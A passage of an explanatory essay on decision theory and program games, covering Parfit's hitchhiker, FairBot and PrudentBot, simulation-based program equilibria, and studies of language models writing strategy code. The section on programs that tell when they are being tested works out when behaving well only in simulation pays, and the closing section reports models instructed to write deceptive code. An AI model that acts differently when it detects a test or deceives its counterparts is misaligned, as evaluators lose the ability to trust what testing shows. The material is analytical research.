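If half the population are constrained maximizers, they do better than straightforward maximizers only if the rate at which they recognize each other (p) is more than three times the rate at which they are exploited (q). For example, if p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, constrained maximizers average 1.3 and straightforward maximizers 1.2. If q rises to 0.3, the averages are 1.25 and 1.3, so constrained maximizers do worse. When only a tenth of the population are constrained maximizers, p has to be more than 11 times q.

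The hitchhiker's condition is much easier to meet. A rescue is worth a thousand times the fare, so if the driver takes payers with probability p and non-payers with probability q, being a payer is better whenever p/q is above about 1.001. The driver also can't exploit an honest traveller, because he pays only after she has rescued him.

### From a good disposition to a rational act

Gauthier concludes that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is also rational to act on it, as he had argued about deterrence. But his calculation compares only the two dispositions. Suppose a constrained maximizer learns that her partner has already cooperated and can't take it back. She gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. Her partner has already trusted her because of her disposition, just as the traveller has already reached town because of his. Lewis's reply to Gauthier applies here too, since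 the disposition can be worth having even if some of the acts it leads to are mistakes.

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss an example that critics could use to support this objection, in which a predictor rewards people who always choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet. People would benefit from becoming like this, but that hardly shows that it is rational to choose alphabetically. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this predictor rewards a way of deciding, whereas the driver cares only about what the traveller does, however he decides it. This difference is real and explains why they consider the hitchhiker problem a fair test. But it doesn't show that having already benefited from a forecast gives someone a reason to do what was forecast.

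Making the disposition binding doesn't avoid the objection. As Schwarz explains for Newcomb's problem, binding yourself in advance turns your future self into an automaton that carries out your plan and no longer makes a decision. A traveller who has bound himself in this way will pay, but he has no choice in town that could be rational or irrational, while one who hasn't can still ask why he should pay.

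Schwarz prefers to change what the agent wants. A traveller who cares about the driver, or who would hate to break his word, can pay her for ordinary causal reasons. If she can see that he is like this, she will rescue him. Schwarz concedes that purely selfish agents might do better over their lifetimes by following functional decision theory in a world like ours. An engineer who had to build selfish agents would then have a reason to make them follow it, but Schwarz doesn't think this makes the theory's advice correct.

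## Prisoner's dilemma between programs that read each other's code

In Parfit's hitchhiker, the driver has to predict what the traveller would do in town. Computer programs can instead read each other's code, which specifies a response to every possible opponent, including those the program will never face. In a program game, each player submits a program that takes the other program's code as input and outputs the player's move. The standard case is the prisoner's dilemma from the first section (2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects).

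### Cooperating only with an exact copy

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, starts from the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. His program cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

If both players submit this program, each gets 2. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching alone. Tennenholtz calls such a pair a program equilibrium. The equilibrium depends on a defection that has probability zero, like the price war in the entry game. The program would carry out its defection because its code specifies it, whereas the incumbent would rather share the market once a rival had entered.

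Tennenholtz proves that the same method can give players any average payoffs that independent randomizing makes possible, as long as each player gets at least the payoff the others could hold them to. In the prisoner's dilemma that payoff is 1. Both players could therefore submit the same program, which checks which player it is acting for, always cooperates for the first, and defects half the time for the second. Their average payoffs would be 1 and 2.5. As with Spohn's dependency equilibria, a proof that an outcome is possible gives little reason to expect it.

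Exact matching is also fragile. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) points out that two such programs defect against each other if their texts differ at all, even when the difference doesn't affect what they do. Players who haven't agreed on the exact text beforehand therefore get 1 each.

### Lawyers and price promises

A commitment of this kind doesn't have to be a computer program. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a divorcing couple in a prisoner's dilemma, where each spouse can be cooperative or aggressive. Each may hire a lawyer, and the lawyers know each other's type. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive toward everyone else, including people who represent themselves. Whatever one spouse does, the other can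 do no better than to hire a flexible lawyer. If both hire one, each spouse gets a payoff of 2, and neither lawyer ever has to be aggressive.

Conditional commitments can be impossible to fulfil together if they respond to each other's actions. Suppose two shops each advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements, because each price would have to be $50 below the other. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each commitment respond to the other player's commitment rather than the resulting action. For example, each shop could base its price on the text of the other's advertisement, as long as the rules allow only advertisements that determine a price in response to every other permitted advertisement.

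Their main theorem goes further than Tennenholtz's. Another of their games shows the difference:

| | Other fights | Other gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **Fight** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Give way** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Each player can guarantee a payoff of at least 2 by fighting. If they randomize independently, their best equal payoff is 3.125, which they get when each gives way with probability 3/8. They average 5 each only if exactly one gives way and each is equally likely to be the one who does.

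Kalai and colleagues achieve this with a lottery that neither player controls. Each player submits a proposed lottery, a fallback action, and a number between 0 and 1. If the proposed lotteries match, the devices add the two numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to decide who gives way. A player who picks her number at random makes the result random whatever the other picks. If the proposals differ, both players use their fallback action, which here is to fight. A player who departs from the arrangement therefore gets at most 2.

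Devices like these let players in any finite two-person game reach every jointly possible pair of average payoffs that gives each player at least what they could secure against a hostile opponent. The players can still choose to play without a commitment. But to reach these payoffs, they have to choose matching proposals from a vast number of possibilities, and Kalai and colleagues find it hard to imagine them doing so unless they can talk first.

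### Two programs that each wait for a proof

Barasz and colleagues wanted programs that could cooperate without having identical source code. Their FairBot searches for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent cooperates with it. FairBot cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

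It is less obvious what happens when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, so both mutual cooperation and mutual defection seem consistent. Vladimir Slepnev, whose proof-based agent appeared in the five-and-ten problem, showed that they cooperate. The argument works even if the two programs are written differently:

1. The first FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the second does, and the second cooperates if there is a proof that the first does.
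2. Suppose there is a proof that both cooperate. From it one can derive a proof about each of them separately.
3. By step 1, both then cooperate.
4. So if there is a proof that both cooperate, both do cooperate. The axioms are strong enough to prove this.
5. By Löb's theorem, there is therefore a proof that both cooperate. Each program finds a proof about the other and cooperates.

The theorem that led an agent to take 5 dollars instead of 10 here gives both players 2 instead of 1.

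The result depends on what the programs try to prove, and making cooperation the default doesn't help. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) discusses CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. Two CupodBots defect against each other, by the same argument with cooperation and defection swapped.

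Duclaux and colleagues also solve the open problem of what happens when CupodBot meets a FairBot and both search only for proofs up to a certain length. In their proof system, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout both programs reverses both moves. But the swap also turns each program into the other, so the pair stays the same. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves. Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, it must defect while CupodBot cooperates, which gives FairBot 3 and CupodBot 0.

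### Telling FairBot from an unconditional cooperator

CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects. Barasz and colleagues also designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and would defect against DefectBot. A player who submits one of these programs gets the following payoffs:

| | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
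|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Someone who watched only games against FairBot couldn't tell CooperateBot, FairBot and PrudentBot apart, because all three cooperate and get 2. But the best replies to them differ. DefectBot and PrudentBot do best against CooperateBot, getting 3, while DefectBot gets only 1 against FairBot or PrudentBot. FairBot and CooperateBot each get 2 when they meet, as two FairBots do, but only the two FairBots are in equilibrium.

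The same difference matters in a population. Suppose a share c of the programs are CooperateBots and the rest are FairBots. Everyone cooperates, so nothing in their play reveals c. But a newcomer who submits DefectBot averages

3c + 1(1 − c) = 1 + 2c,

which is more than the usual 2 if CooperateBots make up over half the population. PrudentBot averages 2 + c, so it does better than the others if there are any CooperateBots at all.

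PrudentBot identifies a CooperateBot by checking how it would play against DefectBot, even though that game never takes place. Barasz and colleagues prove that a program of this kind can't both cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot if it bases its move only on what it can prove about how its opponent will play against it. FairBot and CooperateBot both provably cooperate with such a program, so to tell them apart it has to use information about how they would play against a third program.

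PrudentBot needs an extra axiom, that arithmetic is consistent, to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because it finds no proof that DefectBot will cooperate. Ruling out such a proof requires knowing that the original axioms are consistent, which they can't prove themselves.

One might object that PrudentBot takes advantage of a trusting partner. Barasz and colleagues answer with the case of a woman with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect her friends. The virus "cooperates" with her by not mutating into something that would put her in hospital, but nobody thinks she should return the favour by spreading it. This is a fair point about viruses, but it leaves open how to treat a CooperateBot that a person submitted in good faith.

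### Programs that punish any difference

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot against every opponent in the table, but no program is best against all possible opponents. TrollBot cooperates with a program only if it can prove that the program would cooperate with DefectBot. CooperateBot therefore gets 2 against TrollBot, while FairBot, PrudentBot and DefectBot get 1.

So enough TrollBots can make it worthwhile to submit CooperateBot. Compared with PrudentBot, CooperateBot gains 1 against each TrollBot, loses 1 against each CooperateBot or DefectBot, and loses 2 against each PrudentBot. It does better on average only if the number of TrollBots is greater than the number of CooperateBots and DefectBots combined, plus twice the number of PrudentBots.

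Barasz and colleagues prove a more general result for programs that act on proofs about behaviour. If two such programs respond differently to a third, then some program of this kind cooperates with one of the two and defects against the other. Any difference in disposition can therefore affect a program's payoff, even if the situation that would reveal it never arises. Whether it does depends on which programs other people submit, and Barasz and colleagues don't expect anyone to meet a naturally occurring TrollBot.

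Duclaux and colleagues studied how a population made up of eight types of program might evolve. The types included CooperateBot, DefectBot and a FairBot with a limit on the length of its proofs, and the payoffs were 3, 2, 0 and −1. Programs that earned more than average became more common. Every population they simulated from a random starting point ended in full cooperation. FairBot sometimes took over completely, but it usually coexisted with CooperateBot and a program called TitForTatBot. These three always cooperate with each other, so once only they remained, each earned 2 whatever their proportions.

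The proportions still matter if other programs can enter. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player submits this FairBot with probability at least 1/9. DefectBot can invade a population of only CooperateBots, and another of the eight programs can invade a population of only TitForTatBots. None of the eight earns more against a population of FairBots than FairBot does.

### Copying a simulated move

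A program could also determine what its opponent does by running it. But if two programs each begin by running the other, neither ever finishes. Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) solves this with a program that, with a small probability e, cooperates without running its opponent. Otherwise, it runs the opponent and copies what the opponent does against it.

Suppose e is 0.1 and two copies of this program meet. The first usually simulates the second, which usually simulates the first, and so on. Each program in this chain has a 10% chance of cooperating outright, which ends the chain. On average, this happens after nine simulations. Every earlier program then copies that move, so both players cooperate and get 2.

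Against a player who always defects, the program cooperates 10% of the time. The defector averages

0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2,

so defecting doesn't pay. More generally, suppose an opponent cooperates with probability p, both in the simulation and in the real game. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability 0.1 + 0.9p, and the opponent averages 1.2 + 0.8p. This is highest when p is 1, so the opponent should always cooperate. The same is true for any e below 1/2.

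Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat because it starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's move in the "last round", which here is the simulation. He shows how to turn other strategies for repeated games into programs for a single game in the same way. Unlike in a repeated game, the rounds that sustain cooperation in the program game happen only in simulation.

The method can fail with more than two players. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that a program that simulates each of two opponents with probability 1 − e starts 2 − 2e new simulations on average. If e is 0.1, each simulation starts an average of 1.8 more, so the process may never end.

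### When a program can tell that it is being tested

Oesterheld's calculation assumes that the opponent behaves the same way in the simulation as in the real game. An opponent that could recognize the simulation would cooperate there and defect in reality, for a payoff of 3. If it recognizes a simulation only with probability d, never mistakes the real game for one, and defects whenever it doesn't recognize a simulation, it averages 1.2 + 1.8d, which is more than 2 if d is above 4/9.

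Suppose each player can always replace a program with another that looks the same to the opponent but makes whatever move the player wants. This can happen, for instance, when the opponent only tests the program on a fixed set of inputs, which doesn't constrain what it does on any other input. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if the players also don't randomize over programs, the equilibrium outcomes are those of the ordinary game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection.

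In cases between full information and none, each program received a signal giving the probability that it was facing each of the eight programs. It cooperated if the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with added up to at least a set threshold, called its caution. With caution at 0.8 and signals based on how the programs behave, every equilibrium led to mutual defection when the signals removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent. At 48%, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. With caution at 0.5, 14% was enough, but programs that required certainty needed complete information.

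Partial information can support cooperation here because these programs, unlike Bagwell's follower, aren't certain of the other side's plan beforehand and act on whatever information they receive.

### Proofs that may be too long

A real FairBot can search only for proofs up to some length. Barasz and colleagues note that two such FairBots still cooperate if the limit is high enough. But against some opponents, a limited search may fail to find a true answer.

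Duclaux and colleagues give the example of a program that searches for a proof that its opponent's code is exactly CupodBot's, defects if it finds one, and cooperates otherwise. Against FairBot the search always fails, so the program always cooperates. But FairBot cooperates in return only if it can prove that the search fails, with a proof no longer than the search's own limit. Nobody knows whether a proof that short exists, so FairBot may cooperate, in which case each program gets 2, or defect and get 3.

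Unlike the ratio k for the reciprocator and the opportunist, the opponent's response to FairBot is certain, and a person can work it out by reading the code. But FairBot may be unable to prove it in the space allowed. Two outcomes in the simulated populations depend on whether short enough proofs exist, which is an unsolved question. Duclaux and colleagues assumed that they don't, and all populations reached full cooperation. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9% did.

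### Whose alternatives the code describes

Some hypothetical questions about a program are easy to answer when its code is available. To find out what it would do against DefectBot, anyone can run it with DefectBot's code as input, provided it halts. They don't have to decide which facts to hold fixed, because only the program's input changes. The same is true of Leong's question about the traveller who receives the input "town".

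It is harder to answer "What would happen if FairBot defected against another FairBot?" FairBot provably cooperates in that game, so the question is a counterpossible, meaning that it supposes something logically impossible. Even code that specifies a response to every opponent doesn't settle how to reason from that supposition.

FairBot avoids the problem because it never compares its own actions. It searches for a proof about its opponent and then follows a fixed rule. The player who submits FairBot does compare alternatives, but these are other programs. The player could really have submitted any of them, and the opponent would have responded to each in a definite way. A causal decision theorist can recommend FairBot to someone who expects to face another FairBot, because submitting DefectBot would cause the opponent to defect. In Parfit's hitchhiker, by contrast, the driver has already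 made her decision when the traveller chooses whether to pay.

An agent that reads its opponent's code and then works out its own best action, however, may be able to prove which action it will take. If it can, it faces the five-and-ten problem again.

### Language models as players

Until recently, people who studied program games mostly analysed a few programs they had written by hand. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether large language models could read and write such programs. They gave twelve models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperates.

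The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time with the original code and 84.2% of the time after the researchers removed the comments and replaced all the names with meaningless strings, so it wasn't just recognizing famous strategies by name. Models did worse on strategies that involve chance. The task doesn't require the distinction PrudentBot makes, though, because tit-for-tat and an unconditional cooperator both cooperate for all ten rounds, so the correct answer is the same for both.

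In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. At every stage, both players submitted a program that could read the other's code, and the programs played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Before writing its next program, each player saw its opponent's previous one and the results so far. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some players simply to maximize their payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped. The researchers ran ten matches for each pairing.

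They ran the same experiment with the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 by taking a coin of her own colour and loses 2 when the other player takes one.

In both games, programs used the opponent's code most at the first stage and much less afterward. Players still responded to each other when they rewrote their programs, and a language model classed only 9.9% of the changes as independent of the opponent's previous program. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler and moved toward variants of tit-for-tat. Players instructed to deceive were the only ones who often wrote code meant to mislead, but they didn't do much better than their opponents.

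Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to calculate which kinds of player would spread in a population. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximizers took over from every initial mix of players. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive players could take over, depending on the initial mix.

These results show that language models can predict a good deal from code, but they are weak evidence about program equilibrium. Tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation over ten rounds without reading any code, and the programs increasingly relied on the history of play. A single round has no history, so a program that cooperates only with cooperators has to use the opponent's code to predict whether it will cooperate.
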